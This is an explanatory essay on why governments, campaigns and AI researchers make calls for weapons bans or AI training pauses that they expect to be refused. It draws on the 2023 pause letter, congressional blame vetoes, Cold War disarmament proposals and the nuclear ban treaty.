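# Calls for weapons bans and AI pauses that are not expected to be accepted

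## What counts as a call made without expecting agreement

A call for a weapons ban or an AI pause is a public proposal that others accept a limit on what they build, test or use. Governments, campaigns, scientists and companies sometimes make such calls even though they expect a refusal from a state or company whose consent they need.

One example is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published on 22 March 2023. The FLI asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. A year later the letter had more than 30,000 signatories, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). The laboratories did not pause. Almost none of the early signatories who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec (2023) for *Why They're Worried* had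 much hope of a pause when they signed.

A call made without expecting agreement may come from someone who badly wants the agreement, or from someone who would be embarrassed if the other side accepted. *Words of War*, a study of negotiation during wars between states, treats talks as sincere when the parties aim at an agreement, even if they fail to reach it, and as insincere when at least one party uses the talks for something else. In July 1919, Soviet Russia and Poland, then at war, negotiated in earnest but could not agree. When they met again thirteen months later, in Minsk, during a battle for Warsaw, each side made demands it expected the other to reject.

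### Four kinds of act

The simplest kind is a call on others, in which the caller proposes a limit but promises nothing in the meantime. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, urged the United States to set up a standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, Semafor reported. His proposal included a coordinated slowdown among the leading laboratories if major risks came to light. Such a rule would cover Google DeepMind, but his proposal did not bind the company.

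A conditional offer has the form "we will if you will". Hassabis came close to making one at Davos in January 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing. He answered "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), but he was replying to a hypothetical question and named no terms. In a full conditional offer, the proposer would state what it will give up, what the others must do, and how each side will check on the others.

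Unilateral restraint, in which an actor limits itself without waiting for others, needs nobody else's consent. In the 1970s biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different sources) until the Asilomar conference of 1975 could work out safety rules. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cites this halt as a precedent. The parallel is loose, because the biologists stopped their own work, while the FLI, which trains no frontier models, was asking others to stop theirs.

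Supporters of a ban may also negotiate a treaty without the main possessors of the weapon. In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the United Nations, and no nuclear-armed state took part. Such a treaty is more than a call because it legally binds the states that join, whatever the possessors do.

Actual proposals often mix these acts. *America's Cold Warrior* recounts that in the early 1980s some Americans wanted the United States to freeze its nuclear weapons unilaterally and hoped that the Soviet Union would reciprocate. They were making a call to their own government. The freeze itself would have been unilateral restraint, and the hope of reciprocity made it similar to a conditional offer, though it set no condition. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency under President Reagan, described a similar idea as "arms control without agreements",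 in which each side takes an initiative and expects the other to follow. A critic in The New York Review of Books found this paradoxical because it amounted to an agreement on which nobody had agreed.

The practical difference is who carries a burden after a refusal. Nobody does after a refused call or a refused conditional offer, because the offer's condition has not been met. An actor that has already restrained itself carries the burden until it gives up the restraint, and the members of a treaty stay bound by it. An expected refusal therefore makes a conditional offer almost as easy to make as a bare call, because the proposer can promise a great deal and feel sure of never having to deliver. That confidence can be misplaced, as US officials learned with the "zero option", a 1981 missile proposal that became the basis of a treaty six years later.

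### Signals, cheap and costly

Whether a refused call can change anybody's mind depends partly on what it reveals about the person making it. A signal is an act from which others infer something they cannot observe directly, such as an actor's intentions. Suppose a shopkeeper says that a kettle will last for years. This is cheap talk, a statement that costs its speaker nothing whether or not it is sincere, and a seller of bad kettles would say the same. If the shopkeeper adds a ten-year guarantee, the customer learns more, because a seller of bad kettles would go broke honouring it. The guarantee is a costly signal, an act that an insincere actor would find too expensive to imitate. An expensive gesture that honest and dishonest sellers can afford equally well does not help the customer tell them apart.

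CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, works with a somewhat wider definition. It counts as costly any statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price after backing down. It sorts such signals, with examples from AI, into four mechanisms:

- *Tying hands*: committing oneself in public, before a domestic or foreign audience, for instance by a vote in an international body or a promise to test one's models.
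- *Sunk costs*: paying at the outset, for instance by building facilities for testing and evaluation.
- *Installment costs*: accepting a price that falls due later, for instance by submitting to continuing verification or an accounting of the chips in data centres.
- *Reducible costs*: paying up front for something that may later earn the money back, for instance research into models whose workings people can interpret.

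On this definition, a call can still carry risks for whoever makes it. If a government demands the abolition of a weapon but keeps building it, critics can quote the demand against it. This risk is real but uncertain, and it applies only to those who have something to give up. A campaign group with no weapons or AI models risks little by comparison, though its members' reputations may still suffer. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who helped organise the 2023 letter as president of the FLI, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that people had kept their anxiety about AI to themselves for fear of being called Luddites.

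Cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker, can sometimes inform as well. Using a mathematical model of crisis bargaining, Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, found that such statements can sharply change another state's beliefs when the two sides are negotiating over two issues, but not in the same way when they are negotiating over one. His model concerns threats and resolve, so it does not carry over directly to proposals for a ban. It is still a reason not to dismiss a call merely because making it required no sacrifice.

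### Who is listening

The obvious audience is the refusing party, the state or company whose consent the proposal needs. It may learn something from a proposal it turns down, or even find the proposal useful. One signatory of the pause letter, for example, told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. The refusing party's public is another audience. *Getting From Some to More* (Davis, 1986), a US Navy captain's paper for a State Department seminar, described Soviet arms control proposals as a means of dividing Western publics from their governments.

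The audience for such a call may include third states. In late 1948, during the first Arab-Israeli war, the Israeli delegation at the United Nations helped draft a Security Council resolution urging a negotiated peace. According to *Words of War*, it did so expecting, correctly, that the Arab states would reject the text and draw international criticism for it. Allies may be a more important audience than the adversary. In the 1970s, several NATO countries wanted to cut their conventional forces, and the United States, which feared having to make up the difference, suggested negotiating reductions with the Soviet bloc instead. According to the same book, Washington and Moscow both encouraged the talks but intended them to languish, and the allies largely kept up their spending.

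The last group is the proposer's own supporters and officials. Davis thought the American side used the Geneva arms talks of the 1980s largely to soothe the public at home and in allied countries. The early signatories of the pause letter spoke of reaching regulators and the general public as well as developers. Officials at home can matter most to a campaign, since they can compel a company that will not agree.

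These audiences can react differently to the same proposal. Davis observed that a Soviet proposal might attract some Western governments and repel others. Fred Iklé, an American strategist whose *How Nations Negotiate* is a standard work on diplomacy, warned that outside groups may praise those who negotiate and censure those who refuse without much idea of what is at issue. In a passage that *Words of War* reprints, he wrote that governments that negotiate for public approval "value the act of negotiating as the Pharisee values prayer".

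### Why an expected refusal is a puzzle

If a call's only value came from agreement, one that the proposer expects others to refuse would be wasted effort. Let *p* be the chance of acceptance, *V* the value of the agreement to the proposer, and *c* the downside of making the proposal. The call would then be worth *pV − c*, which approaches *−c* as *p* approaches zero.

Making a proposal can hurt the side that makes it. In war, the side that proposes talks risks looking weak. In December 1877, after losing the fortress town of Plevna to Russia, the Ottoman government sent the European powers a note suggesting peace. Five days later it sent another, insisting that it was not approaching them as a defeated state. Fear of looking weak helps explain why the belligerents were not negotiating on about 83 per cent of the days of war in the data behind *Words of War*.

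One solution to the puzzle is that *V* may be enormous. Someone who believes that a weapon or a technology could kill most of humanity can reasonably ask for a ban that is very unlikely to be accepted, with no ulterior purpose. The other solution is that a refused call has a value of its own, *R*, which makes the call worth *pV + (1 − p)R − c*. When refusal is nearly certain, the call's worth depends almost entirely on *R*. *R* can be positive or negative, and it can be positive for the caller but negative for everyone else.

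Iklé used the term "side-effects" for consequences of this kind, meaning results of negotiation that have nothing to do with reaching agreement. *Words of War* explains that they work through what negotiation theorists call the reversion outcome, the situation a party is in if talks fail. In simple models of bargaining, failed talks leave both sides where they were before. In practice, an offer and its rejection can change that situation, since one side may have gained or lost time or sympathy. New Paradigms Forum's *International Negotiations* applies this to public opinion, saying that talks can show people at home or abroad that a government wants a peaceful solution, even when it does not expect one.

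Davis even argued that negotiations without agreements had advantages for both superpowers. Each learned something about the other's views, governments stayed free to buy weapons as they chose, and a breakthrough remained possible. He also listed dangers, including that Western publics would disown governments they thought insincere and that, without agreed limits, one side would take a step that truly alarmed the other. In the end he favoured seeking an agreement because he thought some limits were better than none.

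### Why motives are hard to establish

Whether a proposer expected refusal is a question about their state of mind, and the people best placed to answer it have reasons not to. A government that admitted to making an unacceptable offer would spoil the offer's effect. Admissions therefore tend to be general, or to come from people who are not speaking for the proposer. The American diplomat David McGaffey, quoted in *Words of War*, thought there had been cases in which negotiators understood that they were not to reach a conclusion, but he identifies none in that passage. Davis wrote more bluntly that both superpowers made public proposals that each knew the other could not accept. But he conceded that nobody in the West knew for certain whether Soviet leaders wanted an agreement, and that informed opinion was divided. Eighteen months after he described the talks as deadlocked theatre, the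 two governments signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles, which suggests that a long run of refused proposals is weak evidence that nobody meant them.

A proposal may also have several people behind it, each with different aims. *The Purposes of Arms Control* separates three aims that policymakers have pursued through arms control negotiations: disarmament, stability (limiting the weapons that reward striking first) and advantage over a rival. The Nixon administration combined all three in negotiating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Officials can have equally different reasons for backing a proposal that fails, so a memorandum showing that one of them hoped for a refusal does not establish what the others wanted. Historians often have no such memorandum from the Soviet side.

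An organiser's later account of what they expected can be unreliable, as the pause letter illustrates. Six months after its publication, Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. But nine days after publication, the Future of Life Institute had described its "central hope" as a pause by the competing companies, which they would use to coordinate on safer ways to proceed. The statements are compatible, since one can hope for what one does not expect. However, by September 2023 the call for a pause had failed and public debate had clearly grown, and an organiser in that position has an incentive to remember the debate as the aim.

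Evidence from before the refusal is stronger. The letter itself contains some, because it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one (Fortune, 2023). People who write such a clause have at least considered that the companies might refuse, though the clause does not show how likely they thought a refusal was.

### Four views of what such calls do

There are four competing accounts of what a refused call achieves. On the first, the proposer makes the offer so that the other side will take the blame for rejecting it. On the second, the call is aimed at the public and gradually changes what people regard as acceptable conduct, even by those who never agreed. On the third, the call influences the negotiating partner, who may refuse at first but still revise its opinion of the proposer or make a counter-offer. On the fourth, sceptical account, the call changes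 nothing or does harm, for example by hardening opposition among those whose consent is needed.

The views disagree partly about whose reaction matters and partly about whether anyone has to believe the caller. A partner is unlikely to change its position in response to a proposal it thinks is a trick. But an audience can still blame a party for refusing a trick offer if it doesn't recognize the trick, and a standard of conduct might spread whatever its first advocates privately intended. The views also differ on the role of refusal, since a caller trying to shift blame wants the proposal refused, while a campaigner trying to change public opinion sees refusal only as an obstacle. Finally, they differ on whether a call can work through words alone or the caller must first give something up.

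## First view: the proposal is made so that the other side takes the blame for refusing

Suppose a government wants to keep a weapon that its own voters and allies want abolished. Instead of saying so and accepting the criticism, it could propose a ban on terms that its rival will reject. It would then keep the weapon, and the rival would be criticized for refusing.

The same proposal can suit a government that does want the ban, because if the other side refuses, the government can cite that refusal when asked why the weapons are still there.

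Political scientists have closely studied this reasoning in cases where the US Congress sends the president bills he is certain to veto.

### Bargaining in front of an audience

Vetoes are a puzzle for the simplest models of bargaining. Congress proposes a bill, the president signs or vetoes it, and after a veto the existing law stays in force unless Congress overrides the veto with two-thirds majorities. If each side knows what the other wants, Congress will write the bill it likes best among those that can become law, and no veto will occur. Cameron and Gibson (2020), in *New Directions in Veto Bargaining*, point out that such models produce a veto only when somebody lacks information. In some versions, Congress misjudges what the president will sign. In the model in Groseclose and McCarty (2000), *The Politics of Blame*, the voters lack information.

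In their model, Congress and the president know each other's preferences exactly, but voters are unsure how extreme the president is. Congress sends him a bill, which he must sign or veto as it stands. Voters then revise their opinion of him based on the bill and his response. He wants them to think he is moderate, while Congress wants them to think he is extreme.

Congress can then write a compromise that both sides prefer to the existing law, but the president will sign it and look reasonable. Or it can write a bill that he will veto, which leaves the law unchanged but damages him. If Congress values that damage more than the better policy, it will choose the second bill. Both sides then end up with a worse policy than they could have had, although neither misunderstood the other.

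A much simpler example than Groseclose and McCarty's model shows which refusals damage the public's opinion of the side that refuses. Limits on a weapon range from 0 (no limits, as at present) to 10 (a full ban). The rival government is either a moderate, whose ideal is 4, or an extremist, whose ideal is 1. Each type accepts any offer at least as close to its ideal as 0 is, so the moderate accepts offers up to 8 and the extremist accepts offers up to 2. The public knows all this except which type the rival is, and at the start it thinks the two are equally likely.

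| Offer | Moderate | Extremist | Chance that the rival is an extremist, once the public has seen its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | accepts | accepts | still 50% |
| 6 | accepts | refuses | 100% after a refusal, 0% after an acceptance |
| 10 | refuses | refuses | still 50% |

Suppose the proposer wants a full ban and knows that its rival is an extremist. Offering 2 would gain it two points of limits. Offering 6 would gain it no limits but would expose the rival as an extremist, so the proposer will offer 6 if it values that exposure more than the two points. Demanding 10 would gain it neither limits nor exposure.

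Calls for total abolition are hard to explain as attempts to make the other side take the blame for refusing. Even a moderate government would refuse to give up all its weapons, and a public that understands this has no reason to think worse of a government that does. The call can shift blame onto a government only if that government's critics wrongly believe that a reasonable one would have agreed.

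The illustration leaves out two complications that Groseclose and McCarty allow for. The public may draw inferences from the offer as well as from the answer. The proposer knows which type of rival it faces, so if the public knows that the proposer asks for 6 only when facing extremists, it can judge the rival before the rival replies. The public may also wonder why a proposer who could have had 2 asked for 10.

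The other complication is that the rival has a reputation to protect. A moderate would rather have no limits (0) than accept an offer of 9, because 0 is four points from its ideal and 9 is five. It may still accept if looking extreme would hurt it more than the extra point. An extremist may accept an offer of 3 for the same reason. Fear of blame can therefore produce agreements that the parties would never have reached in private, which is a reason to make such offers even when the motive is hostile.

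### What presidential vetoes show

Groseclose and McCarty used data from 1956 to 1992 to test the prediction that a president's approval falls after a veto. After the veto of a major bill, approval fell by about two percentage points, roughly twice the effect of a one-point drop in GDP. So refusing a bill does hurt a president, but only modestly. This does not show that Congress set out to provoke those vetoes, because a president who blocks a popular bill would probably lose some support whatever Congress intended.

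The proposer can also get the blame. In the survey experiment described in *Who Gets Blamed When Congress and the President Collide?*, people who learned that Congress had provoked the veto were more likely to blame Congress for the bill's failure, as were people who knew more about politics, even after the researchers allowed for party loyalty and approval. The tactic therefore seems to work best on people who do not recognise it.

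Scholars disagree about how often Congress provokes a veto so that the president takes the blame. Cameron and Gibson summarise earlier work in which Cameron looked for these "blame vetoes" across the twentieth century and found relatively few. He used strict criteria, counting a veto only if it was prominent, came in the run-up to a presidential election, and was followed by a hopeless attempt in Congress to override it.

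In *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, Gilmour examined whether observers had expected each veto. He read newspaper reports from when each bill passed, covering six Congresses between 1987 and 2000 in which the president's opponents held a majority. Of the 78 vetoes that were not minor, reporters had described 30 as certain or expected, and the president had threatened or promised another 17. Only 13 had been in real doubt. The reporters seem to have judged well, since they had not predicted a certain veto for any of the 86 important bills that became law. Gilmour classed 28 of the 78 vetoes as likely blame vetoes.

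Gilmour's figure rests on his own judgement of which issues would embarrass a president, and it covers only periods of divided government, when the tactic makes most sense. Foreseen refusals were common, but he did not count all of them as wanted. In 1995 and 1996, for example, Republicans passed several spending bills that President Clinton was expected to veto, although they clearly did not want him to. Gilmour suspected that they were inexperienced and overestimated their own power. An observer who inferred from the predictable vetoes that Republicans wanted Clinton to take the blame would have been wrong about those bills.

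Cameron and Gibson's clearest example of a blame veto is the Family and Medical Leave Act, which would have required large employers to grant unpaid leave. A Democratic Congress sent it to President George H. W. Bush just before the 1992 election, although he had publicly opposed it and the Democrats lacked the votes to override him. He vetoed it, and they campaigned on the veto. After winning the presidency, they enacted family leave in 1993, so they evidently wanted the law as well as a campaign issue.

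The bill became law because voters replaced the person who had refused it. A government that wants to discredit a foreign rival usually cannot count on this, because the public it is addressing cannot vote the rival out. That public can withhold sympathy, allegiance or a vote at the United Nations, but this is a weaker penalty, especially against a government that does not answer to voters at home.

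### Proving dedication to one's own side

A wish to make the other side take the blame does not easily explain why some proposals are made repeatedly. In the first four years after Republicans took control of the House in 2011, they passed 54 full or partial repeals of President Obama's health care law, according to a Washington Post count that Cameron and Gibson cite. None could get past the Senate or the president. One failed bill would have been enough to show voters who was blocking repeal.

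Cameron and Gibson suggest that the audience for such bills is the party's own base, the activists, donors and primary voters on whom a politician's career depends. These people do not know how committed their own representative is. Some representatives are "zealots", who share the base's aims, and others are "slackers", who only want to keep their seats. The difference hardly matters while the other party can block everything, but once there is a real chance to legislate, only a zealot will work for it.

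Promises don't help the base tell committed legislators from slackers, because slackers can make them too. Repeatedly passing doomed bills takes more time and effort than a slacker is willing to give, so the base can keep those who persist and drop those who do not. The bills are a costly signal, like a ten-year guarantee on a kettle. Cameron and Gibson also describe a second possible outcome, in which neither type makes the effort and the base re-elects both. Their account is a sketch without proof, so it offers an explanation for the pattern but does not confirm the cause.

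A proposer who wants to embarrass a rival should ask for something that sounds moderate, but moderation is unlikely to impress supporters who want evidence of commitment. They may prefer the same uncompromising demand every year. The wish to prove dedication fits the behaviour of many abolition campaigns better than the wish to shift blame does. If proposals are meant to prove dedication, people who care about the subject should give a politician little credit for one speech in favour of a ban and more for years of unrewarded lobbying.

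Cameron and Gibson suspect that time spent on gestures displaces the work of drafting legislation, though they call the idea speculative. They mention members of Congress who used years of deadlock to draft careful bills on tax and health, which were ready when a majority for them appeared. As evidence of displacement, they cite the Republicans' failure to repeal the health care law once the party held both Congress and the presidency. If they are right, a campaign that keeps demanding a ban but never works out how inspectors would verify one may be unprepared when a government asks for a draft.

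### Disarmament plans and the "joker"

In November 1927 Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet delegate to a League of Nations commission in Geneva, proposed that all states abolish their armies, navies and air forces. The other governments rejected the plan, and many of them thought it was propaganda. On the scale above it was a demand for 10, so the refusal was little evidence of who was reasonable, though a public that remembered the First World War might have thought otherwise. The sweep of the plan does not prove that Litvinov was insincere, since a state that felt surrounded by stronger enemies could have gained a good deal from general disarmament.

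The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev similarly proposed at the United Nations in September 1959 that all states disarm completely within four years and close even their war ministries and military schools. He had a partial plan ready in case the West rejected this. The partial plan is better evidence that he expected a refusal than how extreme the main proposal was.

Most Cold War proposals were less sweeping, but a proposer could still use them to make the other side take the blame for refusing. *The Diplomacy of Disarmament* (Nogee 1960) reviewed fourteen years of negotiations and concluded that each side's plans combined popular measures with "at least one feature that the other side could not possibly accept", which Nogee called the joker. When the rival rejected the package because of the joker, the proposer could accuse the rival of opposing disarmament altogether. Nogee and John Spanier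 developed the idea in a book two years later.

A "joker" is a clause that the rival is expected to refuse, placed among popular measures. It avoids the weakness of demands for total abolition, because the public notices the popular measures and thinks the proposal is moderate, while the rival reads the clause and sees an extreme demand.

Nogee's first example was the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. Under the plan, permanent members of the UN Security Council could no longer have vetoed the punishment of violators. Soviet resistance to any change in the veto was well known. Nogee thought the demand unnecessary, because Western states could have acted against a violator under their right of self-defence, and an earlier American draft had not included it. The Soviet Union responded by demanding an immediate ban on atomic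 weapons without workable inspection, which would have required the United States to give up its bombs with no assurance that Moscow was not building its own.

In the negotiations on troop numbers, one joker seems to have replaced another. For years the Soviet Union insisted that the major powers cut their forces by a third, which would have preserved its large advantage in manpower. On 10 May 1955 it dropped this demand and accepted ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops for itself, the United States and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France, almost exactly the figures the Western powers had proposed in 1952. But it now asked states to close their military bases on foreign soil, which Nogee took to mean the end of NATO. In 1957 the United States accepted "in principle" a Soviet proposal to stop nuclear tests, but added the condition that both sides stop producing nuclear material for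 weapons. It formally dropped that condition early in 1959.

On this account, the two sides could seem to draw closer for years without nearing an agreement, because either could safely concede one point as long as the package still contained a clause the other side would reject.

Nogee did not claim that every such clause was a trick. Some may have been bargaining points that the proposer was willing to trade away, close to what Iklé and Leites called sham bargaining positions, and others may have come from unsettled disputes inside a government. He thought the pattern was clearer in Soviet proposals than in Western ones, and he rejected the idea that leaders were simply playing a cynical game with public opinion. His evidence does not fully support his conclusion. Any plan that a government rejects will contain something it disliked, so a historian who looks for a joker in a failed proposal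 will nearly always find one. The government files that might have shown what the proposers intended were still closed in 1960.

### Open Skies

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and allow each other to photograph them from the air. The plan became known as Open Skies. McDonnell (2023) traces it through declassified US records in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA.

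Eisenhower went to the summit reluctantly. Allies and the American public wanted progress on disarmament, but he worried that such progress would erode the American lead in nuclear weapons. In February he had compared the situation to that of Carthage, which trusted Roman promises, gave up its arms, and was then attacked. In June, a panel of specialists met to look for ways to exploit the Communist bloc's weaknesses and suggested a convention on mutual overflights.

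The day before his speech, Eisenhower told Harold Macmillan of Britain that the United States would lose nothing by such an arrangement, because the Soviet Union already knew where the American installations were. McDonnell explains that if Moscow accepted, the Americans would learn where to aim their nuclear weapons, and if it refused, it would look unwilling to work for peace.

Over lunch that day, Eisenhower asked Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister and his wartime comrade, whether inspection of large installations such as airfields would be politically possible in the Soviet Union. Zhukov said it would, and agreed in principle, but Eisenhower had not mentioned aircraft. McDonnell thinks Eisenhower was probably trying to get the Soviet side to reject something it had seemed to favour, though Eisenhower never explained himself. Khrushchev turned the plan down at the buffet on the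 evening of the speech, saying it would only help the two countries' intelligence services, and Zhukov sided with him.

This is close to a textbook blame proposal, except that McDonnell also believes Eisenhower meant it. Eisenhower would have kept to the arrangement and regarded Soviet acceptance as a triumph. In the earlier formula, the value of agreement, *V*, and the value of refusal, *R*, were both positive for him, so evidence that he welcomed one outcome is not evidence that he didn't welcome the other.

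McDonnell does think that the secrecy, the approach to Zhukov and the surprise announcement did harm, because they favored a quick success with world opinion over a lasting agreement. He advises officials not to pin blame in public. But he also says the plan might have failed however politely Eisenhower had presented it, because the Soviet Union would have given up far more secrets than it gained. The idea survived, and a treaty on mutual overflights followed in 1992.

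These documents are better evidence of what Eisenhower hoped to gain than of whether anyone blamed Moscow. The evidence that American officials feared blame themselves is stronger. In April 1958, after the Soviet Union had announced a halt to its own nuclear tests, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote to Eisenhower that opposition abroad to American testing shielded the Soviet Union from pressure to accept American proposals. Concern about world opinion helped persuade Eisenhower to suspend tests later that year.

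### When the rival moves closer

The blame view assumes that the proposer can count on a refusal. The Soviet proposals of 10 May 1955 cast doubt on that assumption because they adopted the West's own figures. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, argued that the two sides were then close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty. He concluded from declassified American documents that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time.

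Evangelista described the situation using two games from the theory of cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would rather see both disarm than both arm, but each is tempted to cheat and fears that the other will. Inspection or a series of small concessions may help. In Deadlock, at least one side prefers that both go on arming, so a concession by the other brings agreement no closer. Evangelista thought the talks of the mid-1950s were a Deadlock. Eisenhower's remarks about Carthage fit this reading, as does his reliance on nuclear weapons as a cheaper defence than large armies.

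If a rival takes up a proposal, the side that made it must either sign, as the United States eventually did with the zero option, or find a reason to refuse what it once offered. In 1956 the United States rejected the troop ceilings it had earlier supported. It set a maximum of 2.5 million troops each for itself and the Soviet Union, and made further cuts depend on political settlements. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, explained that the West had suggested the lower figures under conditions that Moscow did not accept.

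Stassen had a point, since the demand to close foreign bases was a serious obstacle for NATO. Nogee treated that demand as the joker that made the Soviet concession safe to offer. If Evangelista is right, however, Washington would have been reluctant to sign even without the demand, so we cannot conclude from the failure of the talks that Moscow included it in order to have it refused. His account supports the suspicion behind the blame view, that governments propose limits they do not want, but in his account the unwilling government was the American one. Nogee, who did not have access to the files, had seen a Soviet manoeuvre.

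## Second view: the call is meant for the public and changes what counts as acceptable

Campaigners who demand a total ban are poorly placed to shift blame, but many of them instead want people to stop thinking of the weapon as an ordinary means of defence. They believe a ban can help bring this about even if everyone who owns the weapon rejects it.

The people making the call hope to create a norm, a shared standard of acceptable conduct. A norm can influence people who never agreed to it. For example, a smoker who sees nothing wrong with smoking indoors may still go outside.

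### How norms spread among states

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Finnemore and Sikkink divided the life of an international norm into three stages. In the first, "norm entrepreneurs", people with strong convictions, try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, did this after witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured doctors and medical supplies were not spoils of war, and their campaign led to the first Geneva Convention.

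The second stage begins if enough governments adopt the norm to reach a tipping point. Others then follow quickly, in what Finnemore and Sikkink call a norm cascade. These later governments may adopt the norm without finding the arguments convincing, because they want to look legitimate to their own citizens, belong among the states they regard as peers, or have others think well of them. In the third stage, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

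Votes for women followed this pattern. After American campaigners met at Seneca Falls in 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage movement, but afterwards many did.

According to Finnemore and Sikkink, tipping rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted a norm. They conceded that nobody had explained why it happens or could predict when it would. Many norms never reach that point. Some of the women who won the vote also campaigned against alcohol with similar energy, and failed.

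A call that the major powers refuse is supposed to work in the first stage, when the callers need to persuade enough willing governments and can do so without the United States or Russia. The major powers should feel the pressure later, once most of their peers have adopted the norm. Their delay need not stop the process. New Zealand, Australia and Finland gave women the vote first, and Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. But a government that gives up nuclear weapons has to consider rivals that keep them, a concern that did not arise with women's suffrage.

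It also matters which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm's purpose would suffer without it, which for a weapons ban means the states that make or use the weapon. They did not think every critical state had to agree, since the landmine ban spread even though the United States refused to join. But Britain and France, which both produced landmines, had backed that ban. The 122 states that adopted the nuclear ban in 2017 were nearly two-thirds of the UN's members, far more than a third, though none of them had nuclear weapons. Finnemore and Sikkink also say a state can be critical because of its moral standing, and South Africa, which had dismantled its own nuclear weapons, supported the ban. Their theory therefore gives no clear prediction about the nuclear ban.

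### How stigma is supposed to reach the possessors

In October 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 made the case for such a ban in *Banning nuclear weapons without the nuclear armed states*. Its main argument was that a ban would stigmatize nuclear weapons, making them shameful to own, as chemical weapons already are. The stigma would reach the nuclear-armed states partly through the people and institutions they depend on.

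One way a ban on nuclear weapons could work even if the nuclear powers rejected it is through banks. A survey by two campaign groups found 298 financial institutions with money in 27 companies that helped produce nuclear weapons. Many of the institutions had their headquarters in countries without such weapons, including Australia, Japan and Sweden. If those countries joined a ban and outlawed the investments, their banks would have to comply. The companies might then decide that the work was not worth the damage to their other business.

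Norway's state pension fund already had a rule of this kind. Its 2004 ethical guidelines excluded companies that make key components of nuclear weapons, as noted in *A Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons* (2014), a longer study by Article 36 and Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation. The guidelines show that investors can act on such a standard, but also that they don't need a treaty to do so.

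The treaty could also affect allies of nuclear powers. A member could not help others to use or deploy nuclear weapons, so it might have to close its ports and territory to them and withdraw from planning for their use. Five NATO countries (Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey) had American nuclear weapons on their soil and would have had to revisit those arrangements if they joined. Article 36 pointed to New Zealand, which outlawed nuclear weapons on its territory in 1987. The United States suspended its alliance with New Zealand but later restored full military cooperation, although the law was still in force. This suggests that an ally can defy a nuclear power without permanently losing its cooperation, but it gives less reason to expect the nuclear power to change, since the United States kept its weapons.

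A ban would give opponents of nuclear weapons a new argument in parliaments. British politicians were then debating whether to replace the submarines that carry the country's Trident missiles. Campaigners expected members of parliament to find it harder to justify the expense while other countries were negotiating to outlaw nuclear weapons.

Soldiers and officials might respond too, partly because national laws could make them criminally liable for helping with prohibited acts. Article 36 cited Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, as evidence that military professionals can accept a rule their government opposes. The United States resisted parts of the protocol, but it became a reference point for military leaders, and some states that never joined changed their conduct to fit it. But rules about how to fight are easier to accept than a demand to give up what a government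 considers its ultimate protection.

Open refusal is useful in this argument because it marks the refuser as an exception. In 2007 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, told parliament that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers, gave Britain the right to possess nuclear weapons. Once a treaty banned those weapons, his successors could reply only that Britain had not joined it. The campaign group Article 36 expected holdouts to face repeated requests for an explanation at the ban treaty's regular meetings. Finnemore and Sikkink treat excuses as evidence of a norm, because a government does not bother to justify conduct that nobody thinks is wrong. After chemical weapons were used in Syria, every party to the war denied using them.

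Campaigners trying to stigmatise a weapon, unlike people trying to shift blame, have reason to ask for a complete ban. Scholars have argued that rules take hold more easily when they are clear and spread further when they apply to everyone.

### The decision to go ahead without the nuclear powers

The campaign for the treaty grew out of a sentence from 2010, in which the members of the NPT, including the five recognised nuclear powers, expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". Ritchie's *The Story So Far* (2014) recounts that a broad group of states had worked for such language because they wanted to discuss what the weapons do to people instead of whether they maintain a balance between rival states.

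Diplomats and campaigners built on this sentence in an effort that became known as the humanitarian initiative. Sixteen governments signed a joint statement in 2012, 80 signed one in the spring of 2013, and 159 had signed one by 2015. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, experts presented research on the effects of nuclear explosions and the chances of an accident.

The change of subject also gave more countries a claim to a say. Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat who helped lead the initiative, explained why in *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW* (2021). A nuclear war would harm even countries that took no part in it, so their security is at stake too. They had a weaker claim when the question was whether nuclear weapons protect their owners, because the owners were the obvious people to answer that.

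The five recognised nuclear powers stayed away from the first two conferences. France, Britain and the United States called the initiative a distraction from existing work on arms control, and Russia dismissed people who pursued disarmament outside the agreed framework as "radical dreamers".

Campaigners could instead have pursued a model convention, drafted by civil society groups in 1997, with a timetable and inspections for eliminating every nuclear weapon. Article 36 objected that such a convention could not begin until the nuclear powers chose to lead, which they showed no interest in doing. Requiring their participation would let them decide whether talks began, what they covered and whether they succeeded. The Conference on Disarmament, the usual forum in Geneva, works by consensus and had been in stalemate for years.

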